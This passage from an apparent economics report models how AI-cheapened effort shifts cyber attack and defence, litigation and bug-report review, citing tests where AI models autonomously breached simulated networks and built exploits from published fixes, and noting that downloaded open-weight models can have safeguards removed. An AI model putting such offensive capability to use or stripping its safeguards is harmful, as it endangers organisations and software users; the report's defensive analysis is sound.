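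This assumes that later updates never undo earlier repairs. Majumdar and Chavan cite research in which further training weakened an AI model's safeguards, so the assumption may fail for the systems they have in mind. They also show that if an AI system accepts ever longer inputs, its defenders can eventually block each attack while some attack still works at every moment.

Some defences have no finite set of holes that defenders can find and fix. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of missile defence. If ten missiles face ten interceptors, each with a 90 per cent chance of hitting its target, one missile gets through on average. With 100 of each, ten get through. Fraudulent emails may work the same way (this comparison is original to this report). A filter that stops 99 per cent of them lets through ten when criminals send 1,000, and 1,000 when they send 100,000.

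### Holes that the defender can only watch

A defender can't always fix a security weakness it has found. The maker of an old medical device may no longer issue updates, and employees need access to files that an impostor could steal. In such cases the defender can only watch for signs of an intruder, and its staff can monitor only a limited amount of activity.

Easier searching helps defenders who can close the holes they find and harms those who can only watch them. Suppose a system has 100 holes and the staff can watch 20. If each side finds 20 holes, the attacker knows of 16 unguarded ones on average, whether the defender closes holes or watches them. If searching becomes so easy that each side finds all 100, a defender that can close holes leaves none open, but a defender that can only watch leaves 80 unguarded. These are original calculations.

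AI could also increase the number of holes that staff can watch. But watching a hole does not block it, so the damage depends on how quickly the defender can remove an intruder.

### When the attacker gives up

A defender does not have to close every hole if it can make attacking unprofitable. In a second model, Majumdar and Chavan treat an attack as a race to find a hole. The defender first chooses how fast it looks for holes and how fast it repairs a break-in. The attacker observes these speeds and then chooses its search effort, a. The chance of a break-in is

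r·a / (r·a + m),

where m is the rate at which the defender finds holes. In this formula r is not decisiveness but search productivity, the rate at which one unit of the attacker's effort finds a hole. The formula is the familiar lottery, with search speeds in place of pages.

After a break-in, the attacker earns v per day until the defender repairs the damage. If μ is the repair rate, this takes 1/μ days on average, so a break-in is worth v/μ. The first bit of effort raises the chance of a break-in by r/m per unit, which makes it worth vr/(mμ) per unit. Further effort is worth less. If c_A is the attacker's cost per unit of effort, the attacker therefore gives up when

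m·μ ≥ vr / c_A.

As an original example, suppose a break-in earns the attacker $1,000 a day, and one unit of effort costs $1,000 and finds holes at a rate of 0.01 a day. Then vr/c_A is 0.01. A defender that takes ten days on average to find a hole and ten days to repair a break-in has m and μ of 0.1 each, which is just enough to deter the attack.

If AI cuts the attacker's cost to $10, the threshold rises a hundredfold to 1. The defender can meet it by doing both tasks ten times faster, in one day each. But if people still do the repairs and take ten days, the defender has to find holes a hundred times faster than before, in 2.4 hours on average. If neither speed changes, the attacker goes from not trying to succeeding 90 per cent of the time. It spends $900 and expects to earn $9,000.

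How much the defender must spend as a result depends on which of its own tasks AI makes cheaper. The comparison below is this report's own. It follows from Majumdar and Chavan's formula for the cheapest deterrent, leaving aside any capability the defender already has.

- If neither finding holes nor repairing break-ins becomes cheaper, a hundredfold fall in the attacker's cost makes deterrence ten times as expensive.
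- If finding holes becomes a hundred times cheaper and repair does not, the cost of deterrence stays the same. The defender spends the same on each task as before and gets a hundred times as much searching.
- If both tasks become a hundred times cheaper, deterrence costs a tenth as much.

The second case resembles the constant-spending result, although here the attacker spends nothing.

Deterrence may also stop being worth its cost as attacks get cheaper. Majumdar and Chavan find that, with a fixed repair speed, full deterrence pays only if raising m by one unit costs at most L·c_A/(2vr), where L is the defender's loss per day of compromise. A defender whose loss is large compared with the attacker's gain will pay more for deterrence, but when c_A falls a hundredfold, so does this limit. In their numerical example with the cheapest attacks, the best policy was to spend only on faster repair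 and accept that break-ins would happen. Compared with a defender that could only buy faster searching, this cut the expected time under compromise by more than 60 per cent and total costs by 38 per cent. They chose the parameters for illustration and did not fit them to real attacks.

The result holds only under two assumptions. The attacker must know how fast the defender works, which a criminal scanning thousands of companies may not. The attacker must also stop earning once the defender repairs the hole. The second assumption fits a gang that is using a company's computers, but not one that copies a customer database in the first hour. The defender can prevent such a quick theft only by finding the hole first.

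### If both sides speed up

A faster contest can produce more break-ins even when the balance between attackers and defenders stays the same. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models security holes as a queue, in which each new hole stays open until the defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. When AI quadruples the speed of attack, patching and the arrival of new holes, the typical number of open holes does not change, but break-ins rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time because the whole process runs four times as fast.

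Yun and colleagues put the rate of break-ins at 13.23 if everything speeds up except the defender. That seems too low, because 20 holes appear per unit of time in this scenario and the defender can patch only 2.5, so at least 17.5 must eventually end in a break-in. Their other figures have a similar problem, but the fourfold rise follows from multiplying every speed by four, so it doesn't depend on them.

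In the main model of *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026), attackers working on a hole attract others, and each attacker leaves after exploiting it once. The average number of exploits per hole is finite only if the group of attackers grows more slowly than the defender finds holes, and more slowly than the defender patches them after allowing for new holes that arrive.

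In the baseline, the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, the defender finds holes at a rate of 0.25, and its net patching rate is 0.20. Each hole is exploited 34 times on average. When AI doubles the capabilities of both sides, the net patching rate rises to 1.20 and the rate of finding holes to 0.50, but the attackers' growth rate rises to 0.55, above the rate of finding holes. The average number of exploits per hole then has no upper limit, because a few holes stay undiscovered for so long that they attract enormous numbers of attackers.

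The attackers' growth rate more than triples because Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers arrive but not the rate at which they finish and leave. If both doubled, their formula would give 6.6 exploits per hole, down from 34. If new holes also appeared twice as fast, the figure would return to 34, with twice as many holes. These calculations are original to this report. The average number of exploits per hole also stays finite in their second model, where attackers gradually lose interest in a hole. The prediction of runaway exploitation therefore depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

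Cosandal and colleagues' advice to defenders is more robust. A company that finds holes quickly but patches them slowly, or the reverse, is only as safe as its slower step allows. They prove that a defender with a fixed total capacity for searching and patching does best when its rate of finding holes equals its net patching rate.

### Defences that attract more attack

In the models above, the attacker's effort never makes the defender's tools less effective. But if a company relies on software that detects intruders, attackers can use AI to learn how to evade it. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, adds this to a Tullock contest. The chance of a breach is

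q = q0·h / (q0·h + (1 − q0)(1 + δ·d·s)),

where q0 is the chance before either side invests in AI, d is the defender's investment and s is how much useful information its systems collect. The attacker's investment has two effects. It raises h, the strength of attacks against any defender, and it lowers δ, the value of each unit of defence. Bono calls the second effect the adversarial discount.

An attacker has more to gain from learning evasion when the defender has invested more. In this original example, a breach is worth $20,000 to the attacker, who pays $1,000 for each unit of investment, a. Attack strength h is the square root of 1 + a, δ is 1/(1 + a), q0 is one half, and s is 1.

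| Defender's investment (d) | Attacker's best spending | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,400 | 61% |
| 2 | $3,100 | 57% |
| 10 | $4,700 | 46% |
| 30 | $4,000 | 24% |
| 40 | nothing | 2% |

Moderate defence more than triples the attacker's spending, and strong defence stops it entirely. Each increase in defence lowers the chance of a breach, so a rise in attacks after a company improves its defences would not mean the improvement had backfired. The company does get less protection than it would if the attacker did not respond.

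Bono's main theorem concerns defenders with many attack surfaces, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. It uses a ratio, R0, which compares how much a first unit of AI helps the attacker with how much a first unit helps the defender. If the defender has to divide a fixed capacity for handling warnings among N surfaces, then

R0 = α·N / (δ0·s·(1 + γ(N − 1))).

Here α is the initial effectiveness of the attacker's AI and δ0 is that of the defender's. The parameter γ, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much a warning on one surface helps to detect attacks on the others. If γ is 0, the attacker's advantage grows in proportion to the number of surfaces, N. If γ is 1, N cancels out of the formula, so adding surfaces does not increase the attacker's advantage.

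Suppose R0 is 0.5 with one surface, which favours the defender. With ten surfaces it rises to 5 if warnings are not shared and stays at 0.5 if they are fully shared. Even a γ of 0.1 brings it down to 2.6 and keeps it below 5 however many surfaces there are. (These are original calculations.)

The theorem assumes that all surfaces are alike and treats γ as given, so sharing warnings has no cost. Full sharing is also a demanding condition, because a suspicious email would have to help as much in spotting an intruder on a server as a warning from the server itself. Extra surfaces are still not harmless, because the chance that an attacker breaches at least one of them rises with N. R0 compares units of investment, not dollars, so a fall in the attacker's price does not affect it. That price matters most for which victims an attacker chooses to target.

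### Victims who used to be too small

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple formula for the value of an attack to a criminal:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the hole and building the attack.

Suppose an attacker can make $5 per victim and an attack costs $100,000 to develop. A program with ten million users is then worth $49.9 million, while one with 10,000 users would lose the attacker $50,000. The smaller program probably has weaker protection, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, attacking it is not a thousand times cheaper. If AI cuts the development cost to $1,000, the smaller program brings in a profit of $49,000, and the break-even point falls from 20,000 victims to 200. (The figures are illustrative.)

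AI can also raise the profit per victim. Criminals who lock victims' files for ransom make the same threat to everyone, because studying a million computers by hand would cost too much. Carlini and colleagues expect criminals to use language models to search each victim's messages for whatever that person would pay most to keep private.

Majumdar and Chavan's deterrence condition leads to a similar conclusion. When the attacker's cost falls a hundredfold, a victim worth $10 a day becomes as attractive as one worth $1,000 a day was before, if both defend themselves equally well.

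Many organisations do not defend themselves well. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a UK government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent used two-factor authentication. This neglect may have been reasonable when vulnerable companies far outnumbered skilled criminals, because most companies could expect to be left alone. Murphy and Stone argue that AI removes this protection by doing work that used to require a skilled person. They expect neglectful companies to invest more in security, but probably only after suffering substantial damage.

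As with disputes that used to be too expensive to fight over, cheaper attacks can only raise spending here.

Errors matter less to an attacker than to a defender. Carlini and colleagues note that if 10 per cent of attempts fail because the AI reported a vulnerability that didn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10 per cent of the value. A hospital can't accept a one-in-ten chance that an automatic repair will shut down its equipment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that defenders in critical sectors find it hard to adopt AI tools because there are no standard quality checks for them, a constraint that attackers don't face.

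Cheap failure also allows more attempts, but layers of defence multiply, as the blog essay *Failure got cheap* points out. Suppose an intruder must pass three layers and each stops 90 per cent of attempts. One attempt in 1,000 succeeds, so an attacker who can afford ten attempts has a 1 per cent chance of getting in, and one who can afford 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance. A fourth layer would cut that to about 10 per cent. (These are original calculations, which assume that attackers learn nothing from their failures.)

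### Weak links

A small victim's security affects larger victims when their systems are connected. Suppose ten firms share a network, and an intruder who gets into any one of them can reach the rest and cost each firm $100,000. Each firm has a 5 per cent chance of letting an intruder in and could remove that risk for $20,000. If all ten paid, they would together spend $200,000 and avoid an average loss of about $401,000.

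But a firm that pays while the others do not saves only about $3,200, because an intruder may still get in through one of the other nine. Even if the other nine had all paid, the tenth would save only $5,000 by joining them. So no firm pays, although all ten would be better off if everyone did.

Now suppose cheaper attacks raise each firm's risk to 25 per cent. Protecting the whole network would avoid an average loss of $944,000. A firm acting alone would save less than before, only about $1,900, because another firm will almost certainly let the intruder in. If the other nine were secure, however, the tenth would save $25,000 and would choose to pay. Cheaper attacks can therefore turn the problem into one of coordination, where each firm will protect itself if it trusts the others to do the same. (All the figures in this example are original.)

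The opposite problem arises when the attacker has to choose among separate victims. Bono argues that a company that strengthens its defences partly just diverts the attacker to someone else. Each company therefore has reason to spend too much on its own protection. This problem should shrink as attacks become cheaper, because an attacker that can attack everyone doesn't have to choose, but the weak-link problem would remain.

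Companies are also likely to share too few warnings. A company that reports a new kind of attack helps everyone else detect it but gets only a small part of the benefit. Bono offers this as an economic argument and does not derive it from the model.

The table lists the assumptions that decide which side gains from cheaper effort.

| Feature | Favours the defender | Favours the attacker |
|---|---|---|
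| Number of holes | few enough to find them all | very many, or growing quickly |
| Holes the defender finds | it can close them for good | it can only watch them |
| Search tools | both sides find the same holes, and the defender looks first | each side finds different holes |
| Repair after a break-in | speeds up along with searching | stays at human speed |
| The attacker's gains | stop when the defender makes the repair | arrive within minutes |
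| Layers of defence | the intruder must pass several | one hole opens everything |
| Warnings | help to detect attacks elsewhere | help only where they arise |
| Small organisations | protect themselves | relied on not being worth attacking |
| Connected organisations | can count on each other's protection | each leaves protection to the others |

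## Measured costs and outcomes of AI in cybersecurity

By December 2026, an AI model could break into a well-secured simulated company network using less than $200 of computing. AI had also made it much cheaper to find and fix software flaws, but many organisations were still slow to install the fixes.

### The price of an attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated networks without human help. Its hardest network so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security than earlier ones and no planted weakness. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Constantin (2026) gives the costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

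| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The average cost of a successful attack is the price of one attempt divided by the chance of success, so it is infinite for an AI model that always fails. One model could not carry out this attack at all, the next could do it for $429, and a third cut that cost by 61 per cent. Economic models of contests that treat AI as a lower price per page describe only the drop in cost between the second and third models.

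An earlier AISI test gives a rough comparison with human labour. It simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete it, in AISI's tests in April 2026, and succeeded in three attempts out of ten. A later version of the same model succeeded in six out of ten. If an expert charged $100 an hour, 20 hours would cost $2,000, so $168 for a harder network implies at least a twelvefold saving. (The hourly rate is an assumption.)

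Prices fall even faster for work that older models could already do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. On tasks easy enough for both models to solve every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost 28 cents, a 45-fold drop. V4-Pro got less far than Opus 4.5 in the longer simulated attacks.

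The Zero Energy figures understate what a real attack would cost. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A criminal also has to choose a victim, collect the money and avoid arrest. But at $168 per attempt, a criminal demanding $10,000 would cover their computing costs if about one attempt in 60 succeeded, so the other obstacles will mostly decide whether an attack is worthwhile.

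*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

### The price of finding and fixing a flaw

The best public data on defence costs come from the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven teams built automated systems to search 54 million lines of real software for flaws planted by the organisers. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the 2025 final the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and fixed 43, submitting each fix after an average of 45 minutes. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37 per cent of the flaws and fixed 25 per cent. The finalists also found 18 flaws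 that were already in the software.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but this is not the price of finding and fixing a flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that it covers any single success, such as proving that a flaw exists. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they fixed. One user would pay less, because all seven teams were searching the same code. A team spent about $51,000 on average, so if it fixed 20 planted flaws, each fix cost about $2,600. (These are original calculations, and the 20 is illustrative.)

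The teams spent $82,000 of the total on language models and the rest on other computing. Even if the models had cost a hundredth as much, the teams' total costs would have fallen by only 23 per cent.

Outside a competition, someone also has to persuade a software project's maintainers to accept the fix. DARPA later offered the finalists another $1.4 million in prizes for finding and fixing flaws in important software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 flaws by March 2026. That is at most about $17,000 in prize money per flaw, well within the range of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies offer outsiders for reporting flaws.

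AISI's experience with its own systems shows that expert time remains a cost even when AI finds weaknesses cheaply. One model found a serious weakness for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 worth. But when AISI had models read its source code, only its most experienced engineers could pick out the reports that mattered. As a hypothetical example, if they spent 80 hours on this at £60 an hour, their time would cost £4,800. With £1,000 of tokens, the project would cost £5,800, and making the tokens a hundred times cheaper would save only 17 per cent.

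### The race after a fix

Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that most attacks use flaws that already have a fix, because many companies haven't installed it. Attackers can study a published fix to learn what was wrong, so publication starts a race between the people building an attack and the people installing the update.

AI has made attackers much faster. Murphy and Stone cite a 2017 study in which turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent fixes for Firefox and 21 for Windows, it produced eight working attacks on each. Axios reports that the slowest Windows attack took about 5.7 hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* quotes Anthropic's estimate that one person could now work through a month of fixes in an afternoon for a few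 thousand dollars.

Going from three weeks to 5.7 hours is almost a ninetyfold reduction, though the two figures come from different flaws. Suppose a company installs every update after 14 days. If an attack takes 21 days to build, the company is safe with a week to spare. If it takes six hours, the company is exposed for almost the full 14 days. Installing updates twice as fast would only halve the exposure, and to remove it the company would have to finish within six hours. (This is an original calculation.)

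Some attackers already exploit software flaws within a day of disclosure. Digital Today, citing Google's *M-Trends 2026*, reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure. Attackers exploited a flaw in another program, Marimo, in less than ten hours. Two cases don't establish how quickly attackers move on average, but they show that waiting two weeks to patch a flaw isn't safe.

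The installation of fixes has not sped up in the same way. In the UK survey mentioned earlier, most businesses had no policy of installing updates within two weeks. AI can write a fix in less than an hour, but staff still have to check that it won't crash anything, and many updates require them to shut a system down. In Majumdar and Chavan's deterrence model, finding flaws faster can offset slow repair, but a company gains nothing from knowing about a flaw if it hasn't installed the fix.

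Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six releases of Firefox from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Even careful users can't install a fix that hasn't shipped, so only the software's maker can prevent such attacks, by shipping each fix as soon as it becomes public.

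### Flaws with a price tag

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. A flaw in one can let an attacker take the money directly, so the prize is easy to measure. In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) estimated that using AI to search for such flaws becomes profitable for an attacker when a successful attack is worth about $6,000, while a defender doing the same search needs about $60,000 at stake to break even.

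The tenfold gap would be expected even if searching costs both sides the same, provided the attacker takes all the money at risk and the defender is an outsider who receives a tenth of it as a bounty. When a contract holds between $6,000 and $60,000, attackers would search and bounty hunters would not. A bounty of half the money would lower the defender's threshold to $12,000. The contract's owner, who could lose all of it, would find a search worthwhile at about $6,000, the same as the attacker. (These inferences are original to this report.) Owners can therefore close much of the gap by searching before they put money into a contract.

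### Spam

Spam was an almost free form of attack long before generative AI. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that it cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year in wasted time and defences. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, so Americans alone lost about $100 for every dollar of revenue.

The contest models help explain this lopsided ratio. Under free entry, senders won't keep spending more than they expect to earn, so their costs can't stay far above $200 million. Recipients' losses have no similar limit. Their time is worth far more to them than to the sender, and they have to deal with every message whether or not anyone buys anything. The size of the prize is therefore a very poor guide to the harm when the attacker gains only a tiny fraction of what the victim loses.

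Email remained useful despite spam because filtering, like sending spam, became cheap. Rao and Reiley thought spam would have done much more damage if companies had not invested in filtering. Cheap defenses could likewise limit the damage from cheap break-ins, but a filter's mistakes are easier to recover from than a failed software repair.

### Have attacks and losses risen?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in September 2026, according to Martin, that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month, and that experts still saw no matching increase in exploitation.

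Three weeks later, the agency announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. This may not conflict with the first two statements, which compare attacks with the surge in newly found flaws. The third counts attacks in which criminals used AI, and that number can rise when existing criminals change their tools, even if total attacks do not increase. AI-assisted attacks may also be overrepresented in the reports, because the NCSC finds them noisy and easy to detect.

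The agency adds in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, that none of the weaknesses these attackers used were new. Their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked, but the tools were faster, more thorough and cheap to run, often on open-weight models. Ordinary precautions would have prevented almost all of the attacks. The earlier prediction that cheaper attacks will reach victims who used to be too much trouble fits these findings better than the idea that AI has made new kinds of attack possible.

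Annual totals are unlikely to show how much of the damage AI causes. Losses reported to the FBI rose by a third in 2024, to $16.6 billion, mostly from fraud, while ransom payments fell by about a third, to roughly $814 million, on the first estimate by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. Both changes came before any model could carry out a whole attack on a company network by itself, so an effect of AI would have to be large to stand out from ordinary changes in these totals. Ransom payments can also fall while attacks increase, if more victims refuse to pay.

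Insurers' records would be a better test of whether AI makes small victims worth attacking. If it does, claims should rise faster among small companies than among large ones, especially claims involving flaws for which a fix had long been available but was never installed. Better reporting or a single busy criminal gang would be less likely to produce that pattern.

### Access to the strongest models

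AI companies can give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model first. In Project Glasswing, about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to look for flaws before Anthropic had made the model public, according to *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*. Fixes to widely used software also protect companies without access to the model, if those companies install them.

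The head start lasts until attackers can get a model of similar ability. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Earlier in the year, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. The two groups use different tests, so these figures don't show whether the gap has since widened. If it stays at six or seven months, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027, and anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards.

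Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the progress of open-weight models is a reason to stop debating who should have access to the strongest closed ones. That goes too far if defenders use the time well, because the six months before open-weight models catch up are long enough to find and fix a great many flaws in a browser or an operating system. The delay is less useful to a company that takes a year to replace an old system. Some attackers may not have to wait at all, since the NCSC reports that they also buy access from illegal resellers.

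Murphy and Stone call companies with old software and few security staff "trailing-edge organizations". They cite a projection that organisations would spend $213 billion on cybersecurity in 2025, but the spending is very uneven. Only 19 per cent of UK businesses had given any staff security training in the previous year. Murphy and Stone warn that catching up with today's best defenders won't be enough, because attacks will arrive sooner than those defenders expect.

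Most of these companies could afford an AI security test at Zero Energy prices, but they lack someone who understands the results and has the authority to shut down and repair a system. Outside help may therefore be more useful to them than early access to a model. The UK government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks inside organisations across the country.

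### Which side AI favours

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives three reasons why AI could favour attackers.

The first is the cost of computing. If the best results require a lot of it, defenders may be unable to afford them for every part of their systems, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. Later prices make this less worrying. The average team in the DARPA final spent about a tenth of a cent per line of code, if each team searched all 54 million lines (this report's calculation), and the price of routine tasks has fallen sharply. The concern still applies to defenders who need the newest model and must repeat the search whenever their software changes.

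CNAS also expected AI to automate entire attacks. In September 2025 it said this ability was only beginning to emerge, and noted that sophisticated attacks took months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. The Zero Energy results make CNAS's argument much stronger, at least for attacks on unmonitored networks.

The remaining reason is reliability, because mistakes do more harm to defenders than to attackers. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, says this is hard to fix because an attack either works or it doesn't, which gives an AI system a clear goal, while defence often has no such signal. A person therefore has to approve each risky defensive step and answer for it. The NCSC considers safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem, so this seems to be the attackers' most durable advantage.

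The best case for defenders starts with their control of the system. In its 2026 annual report, the NCSC argues that they keep a "structural advantage" because they own the system, can monitor it and can change it. An attacker has to work with whatever the defender leaves in place. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible future in which organisations use AI to find and fix flaws in the software they run, without waiting for its developer. They would still have to test each repair.

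*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that the market used to reward mainly attackers, who could make money from a rare flaw, while only a few rich companies could pay for thorough defence. AI makes many of the defenders' tasks cheaper, including understanding code, confirming that a flaw is real and drafting a fix. The price of a dependable attack need not fall as far, because buyers also pay for secrecy and for confidence that it will work when they need it. The NCSC has seen noisy attacks, which supports this argument, but it warns that later tools may be quieter.

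The most important of these arguments varies by organisation. A browser maker can send fixes to its users automatically, while a hospital with old equipment may have no fix available and no safe time to install one.

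## The time of judges and reviewers, and rules that ration it

If firms A and B spend S dollars in total on pages that cost c each, they produce S/c pages. A judge or official then has to deal with every page, at the reading cost k, so the total cost of reading is

kS/c.

Suppose k is $100, which is ten minutes a page at $600 an hour for a judge, the judge's staff and a courtroom. In the standard contest over $100,000, the two firms spend $50,000. At $500 a page, they file 100 pages, which cost the court $10,000 to read. At $5 a page, they file 10,000 pages. These would cost $1,000,000 to read and keep one judge busy for about 42 weeks. (The calculations here and in the rest of this section are original unless a source is named.)

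The ratio of the cost of reading to the firms' spending is k/c, so once a page costs less to write than to read, the court's costs are higher than the firms'. The firms have no reason to hold back, because they don't pay for the reading.

No court will spend $1,000,000 on a $100,000 dispute, so courts will delay cases, skim filings or refuse to accept some of them. Delay hurts everyone in the queue, including people who filed very little. Skimming makes it harder to tell which side is right, and refusing filings can shut out people with good claims.

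### Bug reports

Volunteers and small companies that maintain free software already face this problem. Anyone can report a security flaw to them, and some projects pay for good reports through a bug bounty programme. One such project is curl, a data-transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. By late October, according to *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, the project had received about ten a day for several days running.

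Many of the early AI-written reports described flaws that did not exist, and in early 2026 curl stopped paying for reports. The reports kept coming, although in the contest model removing the prize should end the contest. Researchers probably kept sending them because they also want public credit for what they find.

The new reports were much better, but this did not reduce the work. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that invented flaws have practically disappeared since the spring, although every recent report involved AI. Stenberg says in slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), that assessing a report takes hours to days and that better reports take longer. A reviewer can dismiss obvious nonsense quickly, so k can rise as quality improves.

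Anthropic, for example, scans important free software for flaws at the maintainers' request. In November it sent curl an automated email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that five were real vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong and recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Almost two weeks later, the team had still not dealt with 11 of the bugs.

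The slides also quote figures from Contrast Security, which sells security software. Scanning one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000. Each finding therefore costs about 9 cents to produce and $36 to review, so k is roughly 400 times c. A vendor has reason to choose a dramatic example, and people who run their own scans don't have to review every finding. But a maintainer who receives such findings from strangers can't tell in advance which ones to skip.

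Larger organisations have had to refuse reports too. Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws found in widely used free software, had paused in the spring. HackerOne, which runs the programme, said that the balance between finding flaws and the capacity to fix them had shifted (statement quoted in Slashdot, *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*). At Bugcrowd, another bounty company, submissions more than quadrupled in three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality (Computing, *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*).

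Maintainers disagree about whether they still owe every reporter an answer. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that they once did, because the reporter offered rare insight and kept it secret until a fix was ready. Now maintainers and attackers can both get the same findings from a language model, and the scarce resource is the ability to tell which ones are real. Stenberg objects that ignoring AI-written reports, as some people recommend, would leave users exposed to real flaws. Both could be right, since a maintainer who runs the same tools will find many of these flaws without reading strangers' reports, but must still check the results.

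Unlike most pages in a lawsuit, a correct bug report is useful even if nobody wins a prize for it. Some of the time reviewers spend reading reports is therefore well spent, and refusing reports does harm that refusing a tenth motion may not.

### What judges have said

In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal wrote that "judges are a limited human resource" and will not always have time to explain why an AI-generated argument is baseless. *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports that Griffin expects courts to need more resources to get through invented material and long lists of irrelevant cases. A Florida appeal court warned in September that busy courts "can drown in a flood of filings" (Wilkins, 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*). The lawyer the court was criticising denied using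 AI to write court documents.

The judges' complaints are impressions, and nobody has published a count of the hours judges spend on AI-written filings. Alex Mok, a Vancouver lawyer quoted by Mach, says the courts there already had too few judges and that AI is at most one cause of delay. But the complaints fit the US docket data, which show more pro se cases and more entries per case.

Hiring more judges, the obvious response, may not be enough. Curl and colleagues cite the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel, whose very rough prediction is two to five times as much litigation. Arbel calculates that moving all public funding for civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would add at most 30 per cent to their capacity. Doing so would also take lawyers away from the people who most need them.

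In debt collection, where court capacity has not kept up with cases, some state courts have passed cases to assistants or run "judgeless courtrooms" with loose standards of evidence, according to Curl and colleagues.

### Fees and deposits

A filing fee raises the entry cost, F, so it reduces the number of lawsuits but not the number of pages in each one. It also keeps out small claims, including good ones. In the earlier example where the side in the right has evidence twice as strong, a $500 fee stops plaintiffs in the right from suing over less than $1,125 and plaintiffs in the wrong from suing over less than $4,500.

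A refundable deposit can separate plaintiffs in the right from those in the wrong better than a fee can. Suppose the court takes a $1,000 deposit and keeps it only if it finds the claim baseless, which happens to 5 per cent of plaintiffs in the right and half of those in the wrong. The deposit then costs the first group $50 on average and the second $500. Weak claims below $4,500 stay out, as they do with the fee, but a plaintiff in the right can sue over as little as $113. However, plaintiffs have to find $1,000 first, and those who can't will be shut out however good their claims are. Someone who is nervous about courts may also overestimate the chance of losing the money.

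A charge per page can cover the court's cost of reading. If the court charges $100 a page, each page costs the firm that files it $105 instead of $5. By the constant-spending result, the firms still spend $50,000 in total, but they file only 476 pages. The court collects about $47,600, which is exactly what it needs to read them. The firms are no worse off, because without the charge they would have spent the same money on writing.

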